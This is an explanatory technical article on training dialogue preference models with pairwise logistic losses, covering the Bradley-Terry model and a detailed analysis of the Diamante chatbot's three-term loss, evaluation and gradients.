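# Pairwise ranking losses for dialogue preference models: learning a score from human, model and random responses

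## Learning a score from comparisons between responses

A dialogue preference model is a neural network that estimates how much people would like a response at a given point in a conversation. It learns from pairs of responses in which someone has picked the better one. Training adjusts the network until it tends to give the better response a higher score. Developers use these models to choose among a chatbot's possible responses and to train the chatbot. Researchers who work on large language models usually call them "reward models".

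*Towards Boosting the Open-Domain Chatbot with Human Feedback* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2022) illustrates Diamante, a method for training a Chinese chatbot, with a user who complains that their cat has started shedding everywhere this spring and asks what to do. One possible response, "Brush her every evening and save the fur. By June you'll have a second cat," fits the question and is lively. "Cats shed in spring. Brushing helps" also fits, but it is dull. "The trains were packed this morning" is unrelated.

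The preference model takes the conversation so far, called the context $c$, and one candidate response $r$. It returns a single number, the score $s(c, r)$, which is higher for more preferred responses. For example, it could reasonably give the lively response 1.5, the dull one −0.5 and the unrelated one −4.

The simpler use of these scores is reranking, in which the system generates several responses and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the network that writes the responses. The chatbot produces a response, the preference model supplies the score as a reward, and a training algorithm updates the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares the preference model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, which supplies the rewards. The difference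 is that developers have to learn the preference model from human preferences.

### Why people compare responses instead of rating them

Asking people to score responses directly, say from 1 to 5, gives inconsistent training data because people use scales differently. A generous annotator might give the lively response a 5 and the dull one a 4, while a strict annotator gives them a 3 and a 2. When these ratings are pooled, the generous annotator's 4 for the dull response outranks the strict annotator's 3 for the lively one, although both annotators prefer the lively response. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, describe similar problems with chatbot ratings. Annotators' habits drift over time, so old ratings stop matching new ones, and the first chatbot a person rates can influence their later ratings.

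Ratings can be turned into comparisons by sorting them, but the results can contain more errors than comparisons people make directly. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* with seven tasks on a crowdsourcing site, each given to 100 people. Some people gave a number for each item, while the others saw the items in pairs and picked the larger or better one. Direct comparisons had fewer errors than comparisons derived from the numbers in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for derived ones. For advertising taglines, where no true answer exists and "error" means disagreement between people, the rates were 29% and 31%. Comparing was also faster in every task, although some of the time saved presumably comes from giving one answer per pair instead of two. Shah and colleagues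 conclude that people do not compare two things by scoring each and then subtracting.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence closer to the cat example. Annotators rated two responses to the same prompt on a five-point scale and then chose between them. When the two helpfulness ratings were equal, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. That figure is probably somewhat too high. The form had no option for a tie, and the researchers averaged only the three most similar of up to five annotations per pair, so some pairs of equally good responses would show a preference by chance. Even so, people can evidently see differences between responses that a five-point scale does not capture.

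The advantage of pairwise comparison seems to extend to AI judges. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), a scale built from five models' pairwise judgements agreed with human ratings of emotional qualities 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points better than direct scoring did.

Ratings are still useful, because a comparison yields only one bit of relative information and picks a winner even when both responses are terrible. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, point out that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can be cheaper to collect than a comparison and quickly separates good items from bad, after which comparisons can rank the good ones. Smith and colleagues found no single best method for evaluating chatbots. Pairwise choice did well at catching subtle differences,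 but individual ratings worked well for models that were alike except for a slight difference in quality.

The gap between ratings and comparisons is also small when training a preference model. Wang and colleagues tested their models on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a model scores the better of two responses higher. Training on helpfulness ratings gave a score of 93.0. Training on comparisons gave 91.5 with the standard loss and 92.7 with a version that gave strong preferences more weight. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons gave 93.7. The case for comparisons therefore depends mostly on what people can judge reliably, though it also helps that comparisons can sometimes be collected without extra annotation, as in Diamante.

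### The Bradley-Terry model

Turning comparisons into a score for each item requires an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Ernst Zermelo had derived the same formula for chess players in the late 1920s. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) uses food tasting as its motivation, since there is no natural scale for measuring taste and tasters tire if they must consider many samples at once.

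The model gives each item $i$ a positive number $\pi_i$, its worth, and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

An item with twice the worth of another wins two comparisons in three. Worth has to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network that can output any number, so it is convenient to write $\pi_i = e^{s_i}$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{s_i}$ gives

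$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}} = \sigma(s_i - s_j).$$

The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference $s_i - s_j$ is called the margin. For two responses $r_1$ and $r_2$ in the same context $c$, the model therefore predicts the preference only from the margin $s(c, r_1) - s(c, r_2)$.

Why this formula and not some other S-shaped curve? Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect a long list of derivations. One of them starts from noisy judgement. Suppose each response has a fixed quality $s_i$, but an annotator perceives $X_i$, which is $s_i$ plus random error, and picks the response with the larger perceived quality. Let the errors be independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on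 the right, so that

$$P(X_i \le x) = \exp(-\pi_i e^{-x}), \qquad \pi_i = e^{s_i}.$$

Response $i$ wins whenever $X_j$ falls below $X_i$. Multiplying the chance that $X_j$ lies below $x$ by the density of $X_i$ at $x$, and adding up over all $x$, gives

$$P(X_i > X_j) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\pi_j e^{-x}} \, \pi_i e^{-x} e^{-\pi_i e^{-x}} \, dx = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j} \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} (\pi_i + \pi_j)\, e^{-x} e^{-(\pi_i + \pi_j) e^{-x}} \, dx.$$

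The function inside the last integral is itself a Gumbel density, so the integral equals 1 and the Bradley-Terry formula remains.

The Gumbel distribution is chosen partly because it gives the right result, but it also has a rationale. If a person's impression of an item is the strongest of many small stimuli, the impression follows a Gumbel distribution for most common kinds of stimulus. If the impression is instead the average of the stimuli, it follows a normal distribution, which gives the rival Thurstone-Mosteller model. Bradley and Hamilton et al. both note that the two models usually fit data almost equally well.

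The assumption that each response has a single fixed quality matters more. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) interpret it for human annotation to mean that each response has one true value in its context, each annotator adds a personal bias to that value, and the randomness comes from which annotator is judging. On this reading, a probability of 0.7 means that 70% of annotators would choose that response.

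Pooling comparisons from different judges can hide their disagreements, as in an example from the 1952 paper that Bradley reproduces. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, making 15 comparisons each. The first judge preferred the three diets 1, 7 and 7 times, and the second preferred them 7, 5 and 3 times. The judges disagreed most about the first diet, but their combined counts of 8, 12 and 10 suggest that diet hardly matters. If they had been judging chatbot responses, a model fitted to the pooled data would have produced three nearly equal scores, with no sign of the disagreement.

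Giving each response a single score also forces the predicted preferences to be consistent. With the scores given earlier, the lively response beats the dull one by a margin of 2, which means odds of $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1. The dull response beats the unrelated one by 3.5, or about 33 to 1. The odds of the lively response beating the unrelated one must then be the product, about 245 to 1. The model also cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

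Cycles can arise when people judge different pairs by different criteria. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reports that Bradley-Terry scorers reached accuracies between 50.0% and 62.9% on four datasets built to contain cycles, where guessing gives 50%. They do poorly because no three scores can satisfy more than two of the three preferences in a cycle. A more flexible model, which doesn't give each response a single score, reached 100% on all four datasets. These results don't measure how often preferences about ordinary conversation form cycles.

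In food and consumer testing, Bradley found that the model usually fitted well. When it did not, one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked. The model might also fit poorly if only one of three responses contained a joke.

### The pairwise logistic loss

Training needs a quantity to minimise, and the Bradley-Terry model supplies one. Let $r^+$ be the response that an annotator preferred and $r^-$ the other. The model gives this outcome the probability $\sigma(s(c, r^+) - s(c, r^-))$. If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. The best scorer, by the principle of maximum likelihood, is the one that makes this product as large as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns maximising into minimising. Each pair then contributes

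$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(s(c, r^+) - s(c, r^-)\big) = \log\big(1 + e^{-(s(c, r^+) - s(c, r^-))}\big).$$

This is the pairwise logistic loss. Both forms appear in the literature and they are equal.

Suppose the annotator preferred the lively response to the dull one. Before training, the two scores might be the same, which gives a margin of 0, a predicted probability of 0.5 and a loss of $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. After training, with scores of 1.5 and −0.5, the margin is 2, the probability rises to 0.881 and the loss falls to 0.127. If the network had the order backwards, with a margin of −2, the probability would be 0.119 and the loss 2.127. Compared with equal scores, a confident wrong prediction therefore raises the loss by much more than an equally confident correct one lowers it.

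Now add 100 to both scores. The lively response has 101.5 and the dull one 99.5, but the margin is still 2, so the probability and the loss are exactly what they were. In general

$$\big(s(c, r^+) + k\big) - \big(s(c, r^-) + k\big) = s(c, r^+) - s(c, r^-)$$

for any constant $k$. Because both responses in a pair share a context, $k$ can even differ from one conversation to the next without affecting the loss. Comparisons within a conversation thus determine how far apart its scores lie but leave their overall level open, which matters for anyone who wants to read meaning into a single score.

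In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this loss outside dialogue, to learn rewards for simulated robots and Atari games from people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. Their one change to the Bradley-Terry probabilities was to assume a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Without this assumption, the model gives a mistake almost no probability when the margin is large, but people sometimes press the wrong button.

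### From text to a number: the scalar head

Bradley's main taste-test example has 372 comparisons among four versions of a product, enough to estimate a separate worth for each version. But in dialogue data, as Sun and colleagues point out, a response typically appears in only one comparison, and the scorer also has to handle new responses that nobody has compared with anything. The score therefore has to be a function of the text.

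Developers usually start from a language model, which already computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads. To generate text, an output layer converts the latest hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To produce a score, developers add a scalar head, a linear layer with a single output:

$$s(c, r) = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at the last token of the response, $w$ is a list of learned weights of the same length and $b$ is one more learned number. The last token is the natural place to read from because these models process text from left to right, so only the final state can reflect the whole context and the whole response. The head is tiny. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers it adds 4,097 parameters, and $b$ is a shared constant of the kind that cancels in the loss. Most of the learning happens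 in the network underneath, which training usually adjusts along with the head.

During training, the same network scores the two responses separately, and only the loss compares the scores. The trained network can therefore score one response at a time. Reranking 20 candidates takes 20 scores, whereas comparing every pair directly would take 190 judgements.

The same network and head can also be trained by binary discrimination, as a classifier that labels each response good or bad without comparing it to another. The classifier's estimated probability of "good" is then used as the score for reranking.

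## The Diamante chatbot: from annotators' choices to a trained scorer

Diamante starts from PLATO-XL, an 11-billion-parameter Chinese dialogue model that Baidu trained on social media comments. PLATO-XL could hold a coherent conversation, but not a very engaging one. Lu and colleagues at Baidu suggest two reasons. Comment threads are public group discussions, and people write differently in private chats. Dialogue models also usually return the most probable response, which may not be the one people like best. Diamante addresses the first problem with new conversations and the second with a preference model, and one round of annotation supplies the data for both.

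### How annotators made the conversations

An annotator writes an opening line on any topic. PLATO-XL then generates candidate responses, and the interface shows seven of them. The annotator can select one unchanged, revise one, or write a new response if none of the seven is suitable. The result becomes the next turn, and PLATO-XL generates seven candidates for the turn after that. This continues for at least seven rounds.

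A screenshot in the paper shows the conversation about the shedding cat after a few turns, when the owner worries that the cat eats its own hairballs. The candidate responses include a question about the cat's age, advice to see a vet and a suggestion to try a hairball remedy. The response in the input box keeps the remedy and adds that the problem isn't serious.

The 147 annotators produced 6,838 conversations with 98,115 utterances, a little over 14 per conversation. They used a candidate response unchanged for 18% of the utterances, revised one for 41% and wrote a new response for the other 41%. Data experts reviewed every conversation and removed any that even one of them found unacceptable. Lu and colleagues used 5,838 conversations for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing.

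### From a turn to a quadruple

Every turn after the opening has a context $c$, the response $r_H$ that the annotator settled on, and the seven candidates the annotator saw. To make a training example $(c, r_H, r_M, r_R)$, Lu and colleagues draw one of the seven as the model response $r_M$ and take a random response $r_R$ from elsewhere in the dataset. For the question about shedding, $r_H$ might be the joke about saving the fur, $r_M$ the dull remark that brushing helps, and $r_R$ the complaint about packed trains.

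The training conversations contain 83,765 utterances, which give about 78,000 contexts once the openings are left out. This is a modest number for a network of this size. To get more training pairs from these contexts, Lu and colleagues draw a new $r_M$ and a new $r_R$ in every epoch (one pass through the data), while $c$ and $r_H$ stay the same. If all seven candidates are equally likely, five epochs will include an average of 3.8 different candidates per context. Redrawing the responses needs no extra annotation and probably makes it harder for the network to memorise particular pairs.

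When the annotator selects a candidate unchanged, $r_H$ is one of the seven candidates, so a random draw for $r_M$ will return it one time in seven. Identical responses get the same score whatever the network's parameters are, so their margin is always zero and comparing them doesn't train the network. Lu and colleagues therefore draw again whenever $r_M$ is identical to $r_H$. Without this rule, roughly 2.6% of the examples (a seventh of 18%) would contain a useless comparison.

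Some pairs of near-identical responses stay in the data. When an annotator revises a candidate, one draw in seven picks the candidate that was edited, so the two responses differ only by the edit. This should happen in about 6% of examples. Such pairs may be especially useful because the two responses share a topic and general style, so the network can't use either to separate them. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) create similar pairs on purpose by having a large language model improve a rejected response with as few changes as possible. Adding these pairs to the training data raised their preference model's average on RewardBench from 72.7 to 76.8 with one large language model and from 75.7 to 78.7 with another. Some of that gain may come from having more pairs.

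### Which preferences the annotators expressed

Diamante assumes the order $r_H > r_M > r_R$ in every quadruple, which gives three pairwise preferences. The annotators' behaviour supports only $r_H > r_M$. An annotator who selects a candidate prefers it to the other six, one who revises a candidate prefers it to the rest and presumably improves it, and one who writes a new response rejects all seven.

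Lu and colleagues call this preference implicit because nobody asked the annotators which of two responses was better. Using it avoids a separate round of labelling, but it is a weaker signal than a direct comparison. For instance, clicking on a candidate is quicker than writing a response, so annotators may have selected some candidates that were only good enough.

The other two preferences, $r_H > r_R$ and $r_M > r_R$, are assumptions, because no annotator saw $r_R$ in that context. Lu and colleagues write only that both preferences hold "in most cases", yet the loss treats them the same as the preference the annotators expressed.

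The method also leaves some information unused. When an annotator revises one of the seven candidates, that choice shows they preferred it to the other six, but Diamante draws it as $r_M$ as often as any other.

### The three-term loss and the joint objective

Lu and colleagues apply the pairwise logistic loss to each of the three pairs and take the mean:

$$\mathcal{L}_{PE} = -\frac{1}{3}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s(c, r_H) - s(c, r_M)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s(c, r_H) - s(c, r_R)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s(c, r_M) - s(c, r_R)\big)\Big].$$

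They call this the preference estimation loss. The model response is ranked below the human response in one pair and above the random response in another, so one term of the loss pushes its score down and another pushes it up.

The same network also has to write responses, so Lu and colleagues add the usual language-modelling loss on the human response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{NLL} + \mathcal{L}_{PE}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{NLL} = -\log p_\theta(r_H \mid c) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(r_{H,t} \mid c, r_{H,<t}).$$

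Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $r_{H,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the human response and $r_{H,<t}$ is the tokens before it. The loss falls as the network gives each token of $r_H$ a higher probability. Because $r_H$ is the only response in the loss, the network learns to imitate human responses but not model or random ones.

Both losses have a coefficient of 1, but this does not give them equal influence. A scorer that gives all three responses the same score has a preference loss of 0.693. The language-modelling loss is written as a sum over tokens, so for a response of 14 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, it would be about 32. Many programs average over tokens instead, which would make it 2.3. The balance between learning to write responses and learning to score them therefore depends on whether the training code sums or averages.

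### Training the network and reranking its responses

Training starts from PLATO-XL's parameters. The network has 72 transformer blocks and represents each token by 3,072 numbers. Each context token can draw on the whole context, while each response token can draw only on the context and earlier response tokens. A single linear layer converts the network's output into the score.

Lu and colleagues cut contexts to 384 tokens and responses to 128. They trained for five epochs on eight A100 GPUs, using the Adam optimiser and a batch size of 168. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose to a peak of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ over the first 500 updates, then fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of updates. If the batch size counts quadruples, training took about 2,300 updates.

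To respond to a user, the trained network generates 20 candidates by top-$k$ sampling with $k = 10$, picking each token at random from the ten most probable ones. The system then reranks the candidates by score. Scoring takes almost no extra computation because the network has already processed the context and the response while generating each candidate, and it needs to process only one more token to produce the score. A separate preference model would have to process the context and response from scratch.

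Scoring from an extra token also seems to improve accuracy. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that their preference models did better when a special token marked the end of the text and the score came from that token. They suggest that the token helps by signalling that the text is complete, since one or two final words can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

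Reranking compares 20 model responses to the same context, but none of the three loss terms directly trains the scorer to make such a comparison. The scorer has to learn from human responses what a good response looks like, then identify which of the 20 candidates comes closest. The candidates also come from the newly trained network, whereas every $r_M$ in the training data came from the original PLATO-XL.

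### Does learning to write help the scorer?

The language-modelling loss helps the network write responses and may also improve its scores. Lu and colleagues train both skills at once partly to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one. But they never trained a scorer without the language-modelling loss, so evidence that it improves the scores has to come from other work.

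Askell and colleagues tested the combination in a different setting. They trained preference models on a large public dataset, such as Reddit comments ranked by votes, then fine-tuned them on a smaller set of preferences for the target task. They compared four options for the first stage: skipping it, using only the preference loss, using only a language-modelling loss on the better text, and using both losses with equal coefficients. Fine-tuning always used both.

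The language-modelling loss alone made little difference. The preference loss alone helped when there were few fine-tuning examples, but with more examples it was worse than skipping the stage. Combining the two losses helped consistently, both for judging summaries and for choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage.

Askell and colleagues suspect that a network trained only on preferences learns "trivial" features, such as the length of the text or the frequency of certain words. These features can separate better from worse texts in one dataset but be useless in the next. Having to predict text as well would force the network to keep track of more substantial features. This hypothesis is about transfer between datasets, whereas Diamante learns and applies its preferences in the same kind of conversation, so it might benefit less from predicting text.

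*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) studies a setup closer to Diamante's. In each, one output layer predicts text and another produces the score from the same hidden states. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on different numbers of comparisons, with and without a text-generation loss on the preferred responses. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the better response got the higher score. HHH-Alignment tests whether responses are helpful, honest and harmless, and MT-Bench contains human preferences between chatbots' responses.

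| Training pairs | Test data | Preference loss only | With text-generation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Same source as training | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 73.4 | 79.8 |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 71.2 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Same source as training | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 69.1 | 73.0 |
| 8,000 | Same source as training | 66.1 | 69.0 |
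| 8,000 | HHH-Alignment | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| 8,000 | MT-Bench | 67.7 | 69.8 |

Adding the language-modelling loss improved accuracy in every row. On data from the same source, the gain was only 1.1 points with 400,000 pairs but nearly 3 points with the smaller training sets. Diamante's 78,000 contexts lie between the two larger sizes. If its scorer behaved similarly, the loss would add a point or two of accuracy on familiar conversations and perhaps more on unfamiliar ones.

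Yang, Ding and colleagues attribute the gain to how training starts. The layer that produces the score begins with random weights, so its first updates can damage features the network learned earlier. They tested this by freezing the network and training only the new scoring layers. With 8,000 pairs, the frozen network did better than the fully trained one on HHH-Alignment (68.8 against 65.1), which fits their explanation, but the two were nearly equal on MT-Bench (67.6 and 67.7).

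They also studied reranking, with a preference model trained on the entire source dataset standing in for human judgement. Scorers with 2 or 7 billion parameters learned from its choices on only 20,000 examples, and each then picked the best of up to 405 responses. For some ordinary scorers, the quality of the chosen response stopped improving or fell beyond about 150 candidates, because the scorer began to pick responses that it overrated. With scorers that had the text-generation loss, quality kept improving. This problem may matter little for Diamante, which chooses from only 20 responses.

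Too much weight on the text-generation loss removes the benefit. Yang, Ding and colleagues used a default weight of 0.01 and found that 0.1 was too high. Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict responses written by GPT-4o and got the best result with a weight of 0.2. Its RewardBench average was 76.8 without the loss, 79.5 at a weight of 0.2 and 76.0 at 0.3. The two groups' weights are not directly comparable, because Zhou and colleagues average their loss over tokens and Yang, Ding and colleagues do not. The weight on Diamante's language-modelling loss also cannot be close to zero, because the same loss trains the chatbot to write.

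The gain also depends on the training text. When Zhou and colleagues used responses from Qwen3-14B instead of GPT-4o, the ordinary language-modelling loss raised the average only from 78.7 to 78.9. Adding a second loss that trained the smaller model to match Qwen3-14B's full probabilities for each next token raised the average to 80.2, but Diamante has no such loss.

Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, show that training a preference model on the wrong text can make it worse. Their model judges edited images and also learns during training to write a critique of each edit. With the preference loss alone, it scored 0.792 on a benchmark of human preferences. Learning to write short descriptions of the images raised this to 0.823, and learning to write the critiques raised it to 0.851. When the researchers shuffled the critiques so that each image had another image's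 critique, the score fell to 0.683.

Even so, the text does not always have to describe the item being scored. Yang, Ding and colleagues also tried general text from websites, books and scientific papers, and with 400,000 pairs it worked about as well as the preferred responses. With 40,000 pairs it helped less, reaching 74.5 on HHH-Alignment, compared with 78.7 for the preferred responses. The results for general text and shuffled critiques probably differ because general text only keeps the network's knowledge of language in use, while training on a shuffled critique teaches it something false about the image. Diamante's text is about as well matched as possible, since $r_H$ is a response to the same context and the preferred member of two pairs. The language-modelling loss therefore probably helps Diamante's scorer, although nobody has measured by how much.

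### How well the chatbot did

Lu and colleagues had crowd workers rate individual responses for coherence, informativeness and safety, and whole conversations for engagingness, each from 0 to 2. Engagingness is whether the rater would like to keep talking to the speaker. A 0 means no, a 1 means the speaker is rather boring but acceptable, and a 2 means the rater would enjoy a long conversation. Three workers rated each sample without seeing the model's name, and the majority rating became the final score. Agreement among the workers was moderate.

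In the main test, each model talked to itself. It received 50 opening lines and played both speakers for five rounds.

| Model | Coherence | Informativeness | Safety | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO-XL | 1.788 | 1.624 | 1.788 | 1.240 |
| PLATO-XL trained on the new conversations | 1.912 | 1.820 | 1.908 | 1.600 |
| PLATO-XL with joint training and reranking by score | 1.948 | 1.920 | 1.988 | 1.860 |

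Engagingness rose by 0.62, or 50%. The new conversations account for 0.36 of this, and joint training with reranking accounts for the other 0.26. For coherence, most of the gain comes from the conversations, plausibly because a scorer can add little when nearly all the candidates already make sense.

Crowd workers also compared the last two models' conversations directly. They preferred the jointly trained model in 74% of cases and the other model in 4%, and judged the remaining 22% to be ties.

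Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on DuSinc, an existing Chinese dialogue dataset. Its makers had not shown annotators any candidates, so PLATO-XL generated the model responses afterwards, and even $r_H > r_M$ was an assumption. Joint training still won 39% of the comparisons, lost 9% and tied 52%. The DuSinc test compared single responses instead of whole conversations, so the drop from 74% to 39% does not measure the value of the annotators' choices. But the method evidently does not depend on an annotator having rejected each model response.

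The method also raised the engagingness of CDial-GPT, a much smaller model with 104 million parameters, from 0.140 to 0.480. The resulting chatbot was still poor, because a scorer can only choose among the responses that the network generates.

In another test, staff members chatted with Diamante and four commercial chatbots about 20 popular topics. Diamante scored 1.90 for engagingness. The best commercial system, Tmall Genie, scored 1.25, and Siri scored 0.75.

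Lu and colleagues had workers rate human, PLATO-XL and Diamante responses to 100 contexts from the test set. Diamante scored 1.93 for engagingness, compared with 1.83 for the human responses and 1.56 for PLATO-XL. Lu and colleagues report significance tests only against PLATO-XL, so Diamante's lead over people could be partly chance. If the lead is real, it is surprising, because the training data always ranks the human response first.

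All of these results rest on human ratings, because automatic measures showed little improvement. BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a response shares with the human one, rose from 2.12 to 2.21. A measure of vocabulary variety fell from 32.78 to 28.47, compared with 33.35 for human responses. Diamante's responses may therefore be more engaging individually but somewhat more similar to one another.

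### Finding the human response among eight

Lu and colleagues also used the scorer to rank eight existing responses to each context in the test set: the human response and the seven candidates the annotator had seen. The scorer put the human response first in 54.4% of contexts. The comparison model, trained on the same conversations with only the language-modelling loss, ranked the responses by the probability it assigned them and put the human response first in 11.2%.

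Guessing would succeed one time in eight, or 12.5%. A second measure, mean reciprocal rank, gives 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and averages over contexts. Guessing would yield

$$\frac{1}{8}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{8}\right) \approx 0.340.$$

The scorer reached 0.693 and generation probability only 0.295. By both measures, then, generation probability did no better than guessing.

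It may even have done slightly worse because of how the test was built. The seven candidates are samples from PLATO-XL, so PLATO-XL gave them fairly high probabilities. The comparison model is PLATO-XL after further training, and it probably still gives them high probabilities. People often write things to which a language model assigns a low probability. The test is therefore hard for generation probability, and the size of the gap reflects where the candidates came from as much as the quality of the scorer.

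The chance figures are approximate because in 19% of test turns the annotator selected a candidate, so the human response is also one of the seven. The paper does not explain how these copies were handled in the test.

A safety test has the same feature in a more extreme form. Annotators provoked PLATO-XL into 1,000 unsafe responses and amended each one to make it safe. The Diamante scorer gave the safe version a higher score in 80.7% of pairs, whereas PLATO-XL gave it a higher generation probability in 2.7%. But PLATO-XL had generated all the unsafe responses itself, so it was bound to assign them high probability. The 80.7% is more informative because Lu and colleagues trained the scorer only on ordinary conversations.

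Finding the human response is also easier than reranking in one respect. Human and model responses may differ in style, and a scorer could use those differences to pick out the human response without judging quality. This would not help it choose among 20 model responses. The rise in engagingness from 1.600 to 1.860 is better evidence for reranking.

### What the ablation leaves open

The increase from 1.600 to 1.860 comes from an ablation, a test that removes part of a method to find out how much that part contributes. This ablation removes both the preference loss from training and the use of the score to choose the final response. The weaker chatbot chooses by generation probability instead.

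The preference loss could have improved the chatbot by providing a good scorer or by changing the shared network so that it writes better candidates. To separate these effects, Lu and colleagues could have used generation probability, instead of the learned score, to select among the jointly trained network's candidates. If engagingness had stayed near 1.860, the candidates themselves would have been better, while a drop back to 1.600 would have meant that the improvement came from the scorer.

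Choosing by generation probability may also be a poor baseline. It could be worse than picking a candidate at random if the most probable responses tend to be bland, as Lu and colleagues' account of PLATO-XL suggests. Part of the 0.26 would then come from no longer using a bad rule. A comparison with a chatbot that returned a random candidate would have settled this.

The separate layer for the score may also have helped. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared preference models with such a layer to models that derive the score from the language model's own probabilities. Both kinds can learn from the same comparisons with the same loss, but those with a separate layer tend to generalise better. So the generation probabilities might have done worse than the scorer even if Lu and colleagues had trained them on preferences.

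The ablation also tests the three-term loss only as a whole. Lu and colleagues did not train a scorer on $r_H > r_M$ alone, the only preference the annotators expressed, so the results do not show whether the random responses help. They did not train a classifier on the same data to label responses good or bad, either. Their claim that ranking works better than binary discrimination, the method used in Google's LaMDA chatbot, relies on work by Askell and colleagues, who did not use dialogue data of this kind.

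## The three-term loss, step by step

The formula that Lu and colleagues use shows what each term contributes, even without an ablation. Each term contributes through the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as a score rises. Training moves scores against their gradients, so a score with a negative gradient goes up and one with a positive gradient goes down.

### The gradient for each score

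Write $s_H$, $s_M$ and $s_R$ for the scores of the human, model and random responses in one context. For a single pair with margin $x$, the derivative of the pairwise logistic loss is

$$\frac{d}{dx}\big[-\log \sigma(x)\big] = -(1 - \sigma(x)) = -\sigma(-x).$$

Here $\sigma(-x)$ is the probability that the scorer gives to the wrong order, which can be called the pair's error. It is near 0 when the scorer is confidently right, 0.5 when the two scores are equal and near 1 when the scorer is confidently wrong. The three pairs have the errors

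$$e_{HM} = \sigma(s_M - s_H), \qquad e_{HR} = \sigma(s_R - s_H), \qquad e_{MR} = \sigma(s_R - s_M).$$

Each score appears in two of the three terms. Raising $s_H$ widens both of its margins and raising $s_R$ narrows both of its margins. Raising $s_M$ narrows the margin to the human response and widens the margin to the random one. The gradients are therefore

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{PE}}{\partial s_H} = -\frac{e_{HM} + e_{HR}}{3}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{PE}}{\partial s_M} = \frac{e_{HM} - e_{MR}}{3}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{PE}}{\partial s_R} = \frac{e_{HR} + e_{MR}}{3}.$$

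The gradients with respect to the three scores add up to zero, because adding the same constant to all three scores leaves the loss unchanged. Since an error is always below 1, the gradients for the human and random responses stay below 2/3 in size, and the gradient for the model response stays below 1/3. A quadruple whose assumed order is wrong therefore has a limited effect on any one update, however large the margins are.

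The network cannot adjust scores directly, only its parameters $\theta$. The chain rule connects the two:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{PE} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{PE}}{\partial s_H} \nabla_\theta\, s(c, r_H) + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{PE}}{\partial s_M} \nabla_\theta\, s(c, r_M) + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{PE}}{\partial s_R} \nabla_\theta\, s(c, r_R).$$

The score gradients thus act as weights that set how strongly each response influences the update.

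### The gradients at different scores

Suppose training starts with equal scores for the joke about saving the fur, the dull remark that brushing helps and the complaint about packed trains. Every error is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The gradients are −1/3 for the human response, 0 for the model response and +1/3 for the random response. The model response's gradient is 0 because two terms push its score in opposite directions by equal amounts.

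The dull remark's score can still change because all three scores come from the same parameters. An update that raises the joke's score and lowers the complaint's will also move the remark's score, up or down depending on which of the two the remark more closely resembles in the network's internal representation.

Now suppose that some training has brought the scores to 2, 1.5 and −1. The margins are 0.5 for human over model, 3 for human over random and 2.5 for model over random, which gives

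$$e_{HM} = 0.378, \qquad e_{HR} = 0.047, \qquad e_{MR} = 0.076.$$

The loss has fallen to 0.201. The gradients are −0.142 for the human response, +0.101 for the model response and +0.041 for the random response. The human-model pair accounts for 75% of the summed errors, up from a third at the start. This shift happens automatically. Once the scorer can easily reject the complaint about trains, the pairs that contain it contribute little, and most of the training signal comes from comparing the joke with the dull remark.

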